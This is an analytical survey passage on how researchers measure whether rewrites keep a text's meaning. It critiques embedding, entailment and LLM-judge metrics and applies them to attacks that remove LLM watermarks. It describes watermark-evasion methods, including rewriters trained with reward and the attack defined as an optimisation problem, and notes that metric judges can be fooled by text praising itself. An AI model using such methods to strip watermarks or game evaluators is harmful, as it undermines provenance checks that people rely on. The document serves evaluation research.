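P-SP gives each word, or piece of a word, a fixed vector and averages the vectors without regard to word order. Suppose all word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, so that different words count as unrelated. For two texts without repeated words, the cosine between their averages is then the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. Dropping "not" gives 7/√(8 × 7) = 0.94, and the true paraphrase gives 4/√(8 × 9) = 0.47. Training raises the lower score by moving the vectors of words such as "shut" closer to those of words they can replace. It changes the higher score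 much less, because "not" is only one of eight vectors.

Because word order doesn't affect the score, "The clinic will reopen, not the pharmacy" and "The pharmacy will reopen, not the clinic" have a similarity of exactly 1. Even so, Wieting and colleagues report an average correlation with human ratings of 0.75 on five years of test data, compared with 0.71 for Sentence-BERT. For most pairs in such tests, similarity in meaning evidently doesn't depend on word order.

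Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it can show that a notice and its summary are fairly close, but not which contains more information.

### How small drifts add up

Studies that use these scores usually set a similarity threshold and count the meaning as preserved if the score is above it. The cosine formula shows how far a chain of rewrites can drift even if each step passes.

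Suppose five successive rewrites each have an embedding similarity of 0.97 to the version before. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14.1 degrees. If every rewrite turns the vector in the same direction, the angles add up to about 70.3 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the original and the fifth rewrite is 0.34.

| Rewrites | Similarity to the previous version | Lowest possible similarity to the original |
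|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

With a threshold of 0.90, a tester who compares each rewrite with the version before it would accept all five, but one who compares each rewrite with the original could reject all but the first.

This is the worst case. If each rewrite turned the vector in a new direction, at right angles to all earlier turns, the similarities would multiply, and the fifth version's similarity to the original would be 0.97⁵ = 0.86. If the paraphraser alternated between two wordings, much as the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment did, the similarity would never fall below 0.97. The scores between neighbouring versions are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which one has occurred.

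A similar problem arises when an editor makes many changes at once. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that replaces words with synonyms. The program keeps a synonym as a candidate only if the sentence with that one replacement has a similarity of at least 0.92 to the original sentence. It then makes all the chosen replacements together. The threshold limits the effect of each replacement but not their combined effect, so measuring the combined effect requires comparing the finished text with the original.

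### Why a raw score needs a baseline

Developers usually validate a measure by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings. The correlation shows whether better rewrites tend to get higher scores, but not what a particular score means. A measure could rank every rewrite correctly while giving all of them scores between 0.85 and 0.98.

BERTScore does in practice stay within a narrow part of its possible range, as Zhang and colleagues noticed. To make the numbers easier to read, they made a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences for each language and each model, and took the average score of these unrelated pairs as a baseline b. The rescaled score is

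(F − b) / (1 − b)

so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones 1. The order of the rewrites stays the same.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, added a more demanding comparison. They built a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and had a different model paraphrase the watermarked texts. The rescaled BERTScore between a text and its paraphrase was 0.63. Between two texts that the watermarked model had written separately for the same prompt, it was 0.13.

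Comparing the 0.63 with the 0.13 shows that the paraphrases are far closer to their originals than a second answer on the same topic would be. The 0.63 doesn't mean that more than a third of the meaning was lost. But the comparison doesn't show whether the paraphrases kept every date and every "not". The useful baseline for that would be the score of a copy with one deliberate error.

Raw scores would have made the difference look much smaller. If b were 0.83, for instance, the two results would correspond to raw scores of about 0.94 and 0.85, and a reader might think both were good paraphrases.

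This affects how to read published scores. Dang and colleagues compared watermarked texts with unwatermarked texts for the same prompts and reported average BERTScores between 0.858 and 0.978. The lowest average was for EXP, a watermark that uses a secret key to steer the model's random choices. In one example, the unwatermarked text describes a visit to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, while the EXP version is about a life-changing programme at Lake Tahoe.

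The narrow range suggests that the average of 0.858 is a raw score. If so, it shows less preservation than it seems to, because rescaling it with the same illustrative baseline of 0.83 gives 0.16, close to te Lintelo and colleagues' figure for two separate answers. A score that low would make sense, because EXP changes the model's choices while it writes and so produces a new answer instead of rewording an old one. The agreement is only rough, since the two studies used different models and texts.

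BLEU scores also need careful reading, because they depend on how many reference translations the testers collected. In Papineni and colleagues' tests, one human translator's versions of a set of news stories scored only 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two.

### Mutual entailment and question answering

A mutual entailment test uses an inference model, which reads two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The tester runs the model in both directions. One cautious way to combine the results is to take the lower probability:

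ME(x, y) = min(P(x entails y), P(y entails x))

An accurate model gives the true paraphrase of the clinic notice a high probability in both directions. It gives the version without "not" a low probability in both directions, because that version contradicts the original. The version with 14 May entails the original but doesn't follow from it, so its two probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.03. The minimum is then 0.03, low enough for the rewrite to be correctly rejected, while the average is 0.50, which looks borderline.

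An inference model processes both texts together and can compare them word by word, whereas Sentence-BERT reduces each text to a vector before comparing them. Processing them together is slower, but that is a weak reason to prefer embeddings for checking rewrites. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that BERT would take about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, because there are nearly 50 million pairs, while their own method needed about five seconds. Someone checking 10,000 rewrites needs to compare each only with its original, which at BERT's speed per pair would take less than a minute in each direction.

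The common training sets for inference models consist of sentence pairs, so for longer texts a tester can split each text into claims, check whether the other text entails each one, and report the share that passes. The test then measures whether the texts state the same facts more than whether they are true under the same conditions.

Question answering gets at the facts in another way. A person or model writes questions that the original answers, then someone who sees only the rewrite answers them:

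QA(x → y) = questions with the same answer from x and y / all questions about x

Three questions cover most of the longer clinic notice: the earliest day the clinic could reopen, the reason for the closure, and where patients can get repeat prescriptions. The one-sentence summary answers only the first, so it scores 1/3. In the other direction, the notice answers every question one could write from the summary. As with entailment, a tester has to run the check both ways to find both omissions and additions.

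The result depends on the questions. Adding or removing "not" changes the answer to "Could the clinic be open on 3 May?" but not to "Which date does the notice mention?" The tester also needs a rule for when two answers agree, since "the pharmacy next door" and "the neighbouring pharmacy" refer to the same place.

A check that takes less computation compares only names, numbers, dates and similar items, which Dang and colleagues call entities. In its simplest form, the score is the number of entities that match exactly, divided by the number of different entities across both texts. The version with 14 May scores 0 because its only date doesn't match, while the version without "not" scores 1 because "4 May" is still there.

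Dang and colleagues found exact matching too strict because it treats "percent" and "percentage" as different. They instead score each matched pair by the average of its cosine similarity and its spelling similarity, which depends on how many letters must change to turn one into the other. This can give a high spelling similarity to different facts, such as "4 May" and "14 May".

### Model judges

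A model judge is a language model that rates how well a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. Depending on its instructions, it can give one overall score or separate scores for several criteria.

Diaa and colleagues used the second approach with Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The judge reads the watermarked text and the attacked version and gives four ratings from 0 to 5. Recall is how much of the original the rewrite takes up. Detail is whether its facts, figures, names and dates are correct. Injection is how much it adds, and contradiction is how far it opposes the original. The last two are faults, so the formula turns them round:

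Q = 5% × (recall + detail + (5 − injection) + (5 − contradiction))

The instructions separate the ratings so that the formula doesn't count one mistake twice. A wrong date lowers the rating for detail but is not in itself a contradiction. A reversed claim is a contradiction even if every detail is right, but it still counts towards recall because the rewrite includes the claim in some form. The judge ignores tone and fluency.

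Ratings of 1 and 2 stand for "an isolated trace" and "a few instances". In a long text with one reversed claim and no other fault, a judge who follows the instructions could therefore give 5 for recall, 5 for detail, 0 for injection and 1 for contradiction:

Q = 5% × (5 + 5 + 5 + 4) = 95%

Diaa and colleagues tried thresholds from 65% to 95% and reported their main results at 90%, so this rewrite would count as faithful. Other combinations of ratings give the following scores.

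| Rewrite | Recall | Detail | Injection | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Long text with one reversed claim | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Long text with a few reversed claims | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 90% |
| Clinic notice without "not" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| Empty text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Contradiction alone cannot lower the score below 75%. The empty text gets 50% because the judge's instructions assign it four zeros, and a zero for injection or contradiction counts as a perfect score. This is harmless with a threshold of 90%, but it would mislead anyone who read 50% as "half the meaning preserved".

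Diaa and colleagues describe the equal weights as a measurement choice and don't suggest that omissions, wrong details, additions and contradictions are equally bad. A tester who cares most about reversed claims could reject any text with a contradiction rating above 0, whatever its total score. This rule would be stricter than the total score on a long text with a single contradiction, which may not suit every use.

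The same study used a separate judge to score each text as an answer to its prompt. The judge receives the prompt and the text, but not the original, and rates fluency, coherence, relevance and informativeness. The score is again 5% times the sum of the ratings. Unwatermarked text averaged 84.9%, so that figure, rather than 100%, is the baseline for watermarked text.

A model judge can also give different ratings to the same pair of texts on different runs. Diaa and colleagues ran each judgement three times and averaged the scores, so totals of 95%, 90% and 85% would just reach the 90% threshold. Averaging reduces this variation, but it can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

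### Human ratings

People trust automatic measures largely because the scores agree with human judgments, so it matters what the human raters were asked to judge. In the similarity tests that Wieting and colleagues used, sentence pairs are rated from 0 for different topics to 5 for complete equivalence. This scale suits pairs that overlap to different degrees. The clinic notice and its version without "not" are hard to rate this way because they share a topic and nearly all their details but cannot both be true.

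Ratings also depend on what the raters can see. Papineni and colleagues asked two groups of ten people to rate English translations of Chinese sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One group, native English speakers, judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other group, native Chinese speakers living in the United States, could compare the English with the Chinese. The English speakers clearly preferred one of two human translators, while the Chinese speakers rated the two about equally. Papineni and colleagues suggest that the Chinese speakers paid more attention to adequacy than to fluency.

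Some raters were also more generous than others, so the researchers compared the marks that the same person gave to different translations of the same sentence. That works for ranking translators, but whether a text meets a threshold such as "at least 4 out of 5" would still depend on who rated it.

In other studies, raters choose between versions instead of scoring them. Dang and colleagues showed online workers an original text with several watermarked versions and asked which was closest to it in meaning and grammar. They hid the names of the watermarks, shuffled the order and used three workers for each of 120 examples. Their own watermark received 56 votes and the runner-up 24. These votes can show which version people prefer, but the workers had to pick one, so even the winner may have changed a fact.

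More specific questions can avoid some of these difficulties. For the clinic notice, a tester could ask whether both versions can be true, whether either gives a date that the other doesn't, and whether a patient who read only the rewrite would choose a different day to visit. Each question tests a different sense of "same meaning", and the version with 14 May passes only the first.

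## Where the measures go wrong

One way to test a measure is to damage a text in a known way and see whether the text's score falls. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored human-written texts, introduced one kind of error at a time and scored them again. The errors included cut-off endings, swapped sentences and negated statements. A measure failed a test if the damaged texts did not score lower than the intact ones.

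Most measures passed most tests, but several failed when the researchers cut the ends off news summaries. BERTScore's precision rose as its recall fell, so the F1 score did not drop. The researchers compared each summary with ten other people's summaries of the same article, and they suspect such summaries agree more at the start than at the end. Some measures also failed on a set of translated talks. On another set of translations, where the two texts were nearly identical, every measure gave the shortened version a lower score. The problem is therefore less likely when a tester compares a lightly edited text with its original.

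He and colleagues don't list negation as a blind spot, but under their rule even a fall of 0.001 in the score counts as a pass. A tester who uses a similarity threshold needs the score to fall below that threshold.

### Negation, numbers and names

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, looked at how far scores fall. In one of their examples, BLEURT-20, a language model trained to predict how people would rate a text, gave a score of 0.67 to a sentence that negated the reference. They also used DEMETR, a collection of machine translations with deliberate errors. The table shows how sensitive three measures were to some of these errors. For comparison, the first row shows their sensitivity to a completely unrelated sentence.

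| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | Sentence embeddings | The same embeddings after training on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gender changed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Misspelling | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

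Both BLEURT-20 and the original embeddings were more sensitive to a misspelling than to a wrong number. In the embeddings, a wrong number had about a hundredth of the effect of an unrelated sentence.

The last column shows results after the researchers tried to repair the embedding model by training it on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, most of them negations or paraphrases. The model became more than four times as sensitive to negation, but its sensitivity to a replaced name fell by two thirds, and wrong numbers still made almost no difference. It also became worse at finding relevant documents: its average score on such tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1.

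Newer embedding models still have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Models built on large language models did only slightly better, at 0.56. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) offers a likely reason. In 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended less on their values than on how they look as strings of characters, by which 2,000 is closer to 7,000 than to 1,999.

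Results for negation vary more between models. In a simple example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose models failed to score a paraphrase well above a negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared the effects of inserting a negation and inserting harmless filler. Some models could not distinguish the two, but others could.

### A check that let every error through

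Software developers already use cosine thresholds to decide whether two texts agree. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original's meaning and raises an alarm if the similarity between the two is below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 instructions whose meaning Frias had deliberately changed. One edit turned "withhold the study drug", an instruction about participants with chest tightness, into "administer the study drug", and the pair scored 0.9608.

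The threshold was far too low, since every altered instruction scored at least 0.83. Raising it would not have helped much, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the altered ones between 0.83 and nearly 1. Even with a threshold chosen on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of altered ones rejected) never exceeded 0.58. A program that accepts everything gets 0.50.

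Frias compared kinds of error using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. A value of 1 means the faithful rewrite always scores higher, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the faulty one always scores higher. The AUROC was about 0.44 for negations. For changed quantities, it was 0.16 on one set of instructions and 0.07 on another. For "must" weakened to "should", it was 0 and 0.125, so a rewrite that softened an obligation would nearly always score higher than a faithful one.

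The reversal gets the higher score because cosine similarity tends to rise with word overlap. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas rewording it replaces most of the words. Frias measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. Typical reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and complete rewordings about 0.06. In the clinic notice, the overlap is 7/8 = 0.88 when "not" is missing and 4/13 = 0.31 for the true paraphrase.

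This pattern can also mislead researchers. Frias built a balanced set of 80 pairs, in which reversals and faithful versions were equally likely to share many words with the original or only a few. Frias also tested embedding models on a subset containing only the reversals that kept most of the words and the faithful versions that kept few, as in natural writing. There the models appeared to do far worse than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons and no higher than 0.04 in the rest. On the full set, the same models scored from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap.

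So the better embedding models do detect a reversal in meaning, but differences in wording can hide it. The balanced set has only ten pairs for each combination, all labelled by one person. Its results are too limited to rank models, but they are a reason to test a model before relying on it.

This matters more for copy-editing than for thorough paraphrasing. Copy-editing leaves most words in place, so a harmful edit and a harmless one may both score close to 1. A thorough paraphraser changes most words whether or not it makes a mistake, so overlap gives faulty rewrites less of an advantage, and the choice of embedding model probably matters more.

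### Who did what to whom

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same, and "The author saved the lawyer", which swaps the roles. P-SP ignores word order, so it wrongly scores the swapped sentence higher than the passive. The swapped sentence has the same words as the original and scores 1, while the passive scores less because it adds "was" and "by".

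Other embedding models do take account of word order. *Sentence Smith* (2025) introduced a way to test them, using a program that converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element, such as which animal bites the other, and turns the graph back into a sentence. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages. The model being tested receives a sentence in another language, its English translation and an altered version of the translation. In one example, a sentence in Romansh, a Swiss language, says the doctor believes the treatment works, and the altered English version says the doctor doesn't believe it. The model succeeds if it places the original sentence closer to the correct translation than to the altered one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

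LaBSE, a model built for matching translations, came second overall, with 88 percent accuracy. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has more than ten times as many parameters, scored 80 percent, and the smallest model in the same family scored 69 percent. Negation was consistently the easiest edit for the models. They did worse on edits that swapped roles or replaced a word with its antonym or a more general term, such as "penguin" with "bird".

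In both Michail and colleagues' and Frias's tests, other errors were harder to catch than negation, despite negation having the worst reputation. Studies that check only whether a measure reacts to "not" may therefore overestimate that measure. Michail and colleagues' test is also easier in one respect than judging a rewrite, because a measure passes if it scores the correct sentence higher than the altered one by any margin, even if both scores are well above a study's threshold.

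### One change in a long text

Each altered text in Michail and colleagues' test contains only one changed sentence, however long the text is. On one collection, accuracy was 16 percent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. On another, compared with single sentences, it was 9.4 percent lower for texts of several sentences and 15.4 percent lower for paragraphs.

A long sentence can have the same effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars, in which additional funding "may be available". Its embedding similarity with the original was 0.96 after adding two words that kept the statement positive, and 0.98 after adding "not".

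The position of an error can also affect the score. In one experiment, He and colleagues replaced ten tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens and scored them with MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts. With the usual version of MAUVE, based on GPT-2, the score fell by 1.3 percent when the random tokens were at the start, 6.5 percent in the middle and 99.4 percent at the end. This version represents each passage by GPT-2's vector for its last token, which mostly reflects the words just before it. With a version based on a different language model, the score fell sharply in all three cases.

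One remedy is to compare the texts sentence by sentence and report the lowest score as well as the average. If 19 of 20 sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.30, the average is 0.92, which would pass a threshold of 0.90, but the lowest score identifies the damaged sentence. The tester first has to match up the sentences, which is difficult when a paraphraser has merged, split or reordered them. The lowest score also helps only if the measure scores the faulty sentence low, and in Frias's case the score was 0.9608.

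### Shared words and shared topics

Similarity measures can also score texts as similar just because they share a subject. Frias tested nine configurations of embedding models in a widely used tool that accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, the tool accepted 43 to 85 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. A second tool is meant to delete documents that repeat others, but in 20 to 90 percent of cases it deleted the document that disagreed. The tools' own test suites contained no pairs of texts with similar wording but opposite meanings.

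BERTScore can be higher for a damaged text than for a fluent paraphrase. In *The Mark Fades*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deleted one word in five at random from watermarked texts, and the resulting versions scored 0.82 on average. Their own paraphrases of the same texts, which were complete and fluent, scored between 0.73 and 0.76. Random deletion breaks sentences and will sometimes remove a "not" or a date, but every remaining word has an exact counterpart in the original.

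Texts with 80 percent of their words missing had a BERTScore of 0.56, while texts that a language model had translated into another language and back scored only 0.35. Yet the back-translations shared far more phrases with the originals, with a BLEU score of 29 out of 100 against 0.3 for the texts with missing words. It is hard to believe that the back-translations kept less of the meaning than texts with only a fifth of their words left, so something may have gone wrong in producing or scoring them. Someone who saw only the BERTScore of 0.35 could not have noticed this discrepancy.

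### Thresholds that do not carry over

A threshold that works on one set of texts may fail on another. In Frias's balanced set, the best cosine threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, depending on the model and task. Frias also applied five thresholds from existing software or published advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Across 90 combinations of model, threshold and task, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525, and it never exceeded 0.70.

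Frias tried to repair the check by taking word overlap into account, tuned the repair on the balanced set, and then applied it to the two sets of instructions on which the original check had failed. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set but only 0.53 on the other, which came from a separate writing session. An inference model of the kind used for mutual entailment did no better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on one set and 0.53 on the other.

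That suggests replacing embeddings with entailment may not solve the problem, though the second set had only 40 pairs and the uncertainty is large, from 0.36 to 0.71. Michail and colleagues had better results using an inference model in both directions to discard altered sentences that were still too close to the original. They checked 200 of the remaining pairs from each collection by hand, and at least 99 percent differed in meaning. That check doesn't measure how many real changes the model missed.

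Performance also varies by language. In Michail and colleagues' test, models did better in languages with more text in a common training collection (rank correlation 0.77 on one set of languages). For Romansh, accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percent below a model's average, and the models ranked in a different order. The embedding model that works best across many languages may be a poor choice for a particular small language. A threshold checked only on English news may not catch the same errors in another language or in legal letters.

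### Biased and inconsistent judges

Language models that grade texts can make a different kind of mistake, giving a high score to a text that only claims to be good. He et al. tested UniEval, which scores a summary by the probability that a language model answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions about it. When they replaced the summaries with a text that only described itself as a coherent, consistent and relevant summary, it scored 0.905 overall, compared with 0.864 for real summaries written by people. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap, correctly gave the fake text a lower score, 0.126 compared with 0.286 for the real summaries.

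They also found that models give higher scores to text from related models. Small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 wrote continuations of Wikipedia articles, and each version then scored all the continuations by the probability it assigned to them. The small and medium versions both scored their own text above the large version's. A larger model from another developer ranked the three by size. In a similar test with summaries, scorers based on two model families, BART and T5, each gave higher scores to summaries from their own family. The bias was weaker when the scorer compared the summary with a reference text, as a judge of paraphrases would compare a rewrite with the original.

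These models were much smaller than today's judges, and UniEval had not been trained to follow instructions. The biases they showed are therefore worth testing for, but we can't infer from these results how strong those biases are in current judges. As a precaution, a tester can choose a judge from a different model family than the paraphraser and remove any sentence in the rewrite that describes the rewrite's own quality.

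A judge's inconsistency matters most near the threshold. Suppose its scores for one pair of texts are normally distributed, with a mean of 92% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the threshold is 90%, a single score would fall below it, and the rewrite would be rejected, about 34% of the time. The average of three scores has a standard deviation of 5/√3 = 2.9 points and would still fall below the threshold about 24% of the time. Running the judge twice and counting the verdicts that change would show how much of a reported success rate is due to luck.

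### The precedent of adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples faced the same problem several years before most work on removing watermarks. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. The change to an image can be too small to see, but any change to a text is visible and may alter its meaning, in which case the model is right to give a different answer.

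Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, made this point about machine translation. Without a check on meaning, they observed, an attacker could change "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and claim success when the translation changed. They therefore proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the translation. If s is the similarity between the original input and the altered one, and d is the share of its quality score that the translation loses, then

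success = s + d

A total above 1 means that the attack did more damage to the translation than to the input.

They compared three ways of changing up to three words in a sentence. The first allowed any replacement, the second only words with similar vectors, and the third only misspellings, such as "Puorquoi" for the French "Pourquoi" ("why"). In one test on translation from Czech into English, the totals were 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 for any replacement, 0.78 + 0.15 = 0.93 for similar words and 0.83 + 0.24 = 1.07 for misspellings. Only misspellings consistently scored above 1. Allowing any replacement would have looked like the best attack if judged by d alone, because it had the highest d (the second number in each sum).

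To choose a measure for s, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 to 5. A 3 means that only details differ, and a 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreements. BLEU had a correlation of 0.42 with these ratings. METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and related word forms, had 0.44, and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, had 0.59.

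Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90 percent had a chrF score above 78 out of 100. A threshold of 78 would keep most of the good pairs, but this figure doesn't show how many bad ones it would also keep. The threshold wouldn't suit paraphrases, because a good paraphrase may share few characters with the original, unlike a misspelled word, which keeps most of them.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, went further and reset the thresholds of an existing attack. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's label changes, for example from "positive review" to "negative review". Both programs used similarity thresholds to preserve meaning, but TextFooler still turned one review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly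 sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were. The researchers avoided that question because they believed people might call texts similar simply for sharing most of their words.

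They then used human ratings to find stricter thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.50 to 0.90, and set the minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results, including two datasets of sentence pairs (SNLI and MNLI) that they had not collected ratings for.

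| Dataset | Human rating before | Human rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The requirements about meaning caused most of the fall. On Yelp, success rose from 5.3 to 5.8 percent without the grammar checker, to 22.9 percent without the sentence threshold and to 74.6 percent without the word threshold.

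The share of Yelp reviews that could be attacked without changing their meaning may be higher than 5.3 percent, because strict thresholds also reject some faithful rewrites and replacing single words is only one way to rewrite a text. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people also tried to fool a classifier by replacing single words. Their texts were about as natural as the machines', which suggests that the restriction to single words itself makes the task difficult.

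TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but its lead came from more lenient constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, with 95.0 percent against TextFooler's 91.1 percent under the loose thresholds and 12.0 percent against 10.6 percent under the strict ones. Two watermark removal attacks could be misranked in the same way if one study accepts a similarity of 0.70 and another requires 0.90.

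Morris and colleagues chose the 0.98 threshold for one embedding model and for texts in which only a few words change, so it isn't a general standard. With another embedding model, one of Frias's altered instructions scored 0.9997. A paraphrase that changes every sentence may score well below 0.98 even if it contains no errors.

### When the score becomes the target

None of these tests use rewrites designed to score well on the measure being tested. A developer who uses a measure to train a rewriter, or to choose among its outputs, gets rewrites that are optimized for that measure. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which revisits the 2019 work on translation, notes that later researchers had already used the 2019 measures as rewards for training attack programs.

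A score reflects partly how well a rewrite keeps the meaning and partly error. Picking the highest of many scores tends to pick rewrites with lucky errors as well as good ones. If r is the correlation between the score and human ratings, and the relationship is roughly linear, then

expected human rating = r × score

where both are in standard deviations above their averages. P-SP had an average correlation of 0.75 with human ratings in its developers' tests. A rewrite whose P-SP score is two standard deviations above average should therefore be only about 1.5 above average in human eyes. Training can widen the gap, because the rewriter may learn to produce kinds of text that were not in those tests and for which the correlation is weaker.

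In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite watermarked text, using P-SP both as part of the reward and to decide which rewrites had kept the meaning, with a threshold of 0.70. On long texts with one watermark, a model's rewrites averaged 0.92 with the training and 0.85 without it.

The increase may have come from the model learning to preserve meaning better, or from it learning what P-SP scores highly, such as keeping the right vocabulary in any order. Both probably contributed, but P-SP can't distinguish them, and the main results use no other measure of meaning. The threshold was of some use, since it rejected most of a rival method's rewrites, which averaged only 0.47. It can detect a large drop in quality, but passing it is weak evidence that the trained model's rewrites contain no reversed claims or wrong numbers.

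Zhao and colleagues used a search program instead of training a model. The program generates many versions of a text and favours those that combine high embedding similarity with other desired properties. When similarity was the only goal, the BERTScore was exactly 1, which suggests that the program returned the original text. Their main results report BERTScore, ROUGE-L and BLEU instead of the similarity score that guided the search. This is better than reusing the same score, but BERTScore and embedding similarity both compare vectors from language models, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. ROUGE-L and BLEU are more independent, but they penalise any change of wording, so a low score could reflect either an error or a good paraphrase.

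### Checks that the rewriter did not train on

The natural remedy is to reserve at least one measure for the final evaluation and not use it in training or selection. It should work differently from the measure that guided the rewriter. If the reward was an embedding score, for example, the final evaluation could use questions about names, dates and conditions, or a judge from another model family. The reserved measure becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the rewriter until it passes, because they are then optimizing for that measure too.

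The final measure needs to be tested on the kind of text it will be used on. A tester can take rewrites that people have approved, insert one error into a copy of each, and count how many altered copies the measure rejects and how many approved rewrites it accepts. Frias recommends including pairs that have opposite meanings but nearly the same words, and pairs that have the same meaning but few words in common. Somebody other than the developers should write some of the pairs, because Frias's repair did well on one of the project's own sets of instructions but failed on the set written separately.

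People still have to read some of the rewrites, and they need precise questions. Morris and colleagues' raters judged whether the changes preserved the meaning. Asking about one claim at a time is safer for a long text, because a reader can miss a changed date in 1,500 words as easily as an average can hide it.

Sample size limits what such a check can establish. If the true share of faulty rewrites is p, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who reads 100 rewrites and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 percent are faulty. Lowering that limit to 1 percent requires reading about 300 rewrites and finding no errors.

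## When a watermark has been removed and the meaning kept

Researchers can check whether a rewrite has removed a watermark by running the detector. Whether they count the rewrite as keeping the meaning depends on which sense of "same meaning" they choose, how they measure it and where they set the threshold. These choices can change a reported success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%.

### Removal as a constrained problem

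Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*, and Hwang, Park and Ok (2026), in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, define the attacker's task in almost the same way. Let x be a watermarked text, F(x) the attacker's rewrite, and D a detector that returns 1 if it flags a text and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants the rewriting method F that makes detection as rare as possible while the similarity to the original stays at or above a threshold ε:

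minimise E[D(F(x))] subject to sim(F(x), x) ≥ ε

E stands for the average over many texts, and sim can be any measure of similarity.

Hwang and colleagues point out that removing a watermark is trivial if the meaning doesn't have to be kept, because anyone can give the same prompt to a model that has no watermark. If asked for a notice about a clinic's reopening, such a model might write "The clinic will reopen on 12 June". The detector will find no watermark, and the notice may be a good answer to the prompt, but its date won't be the one in the original text.

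The definition leaves open both the measure and the value of ε. It does apply the constraint to every single rewrite, which the two studies' experiments don't do. They compute the attack success rate over all rewrites, whatever their similarity to the original, and report the average similarity separately. A figure that matched the definition would be

joint success = share of texts with D(F(x)) = 0 and sim(F(x), x) ≥ ε

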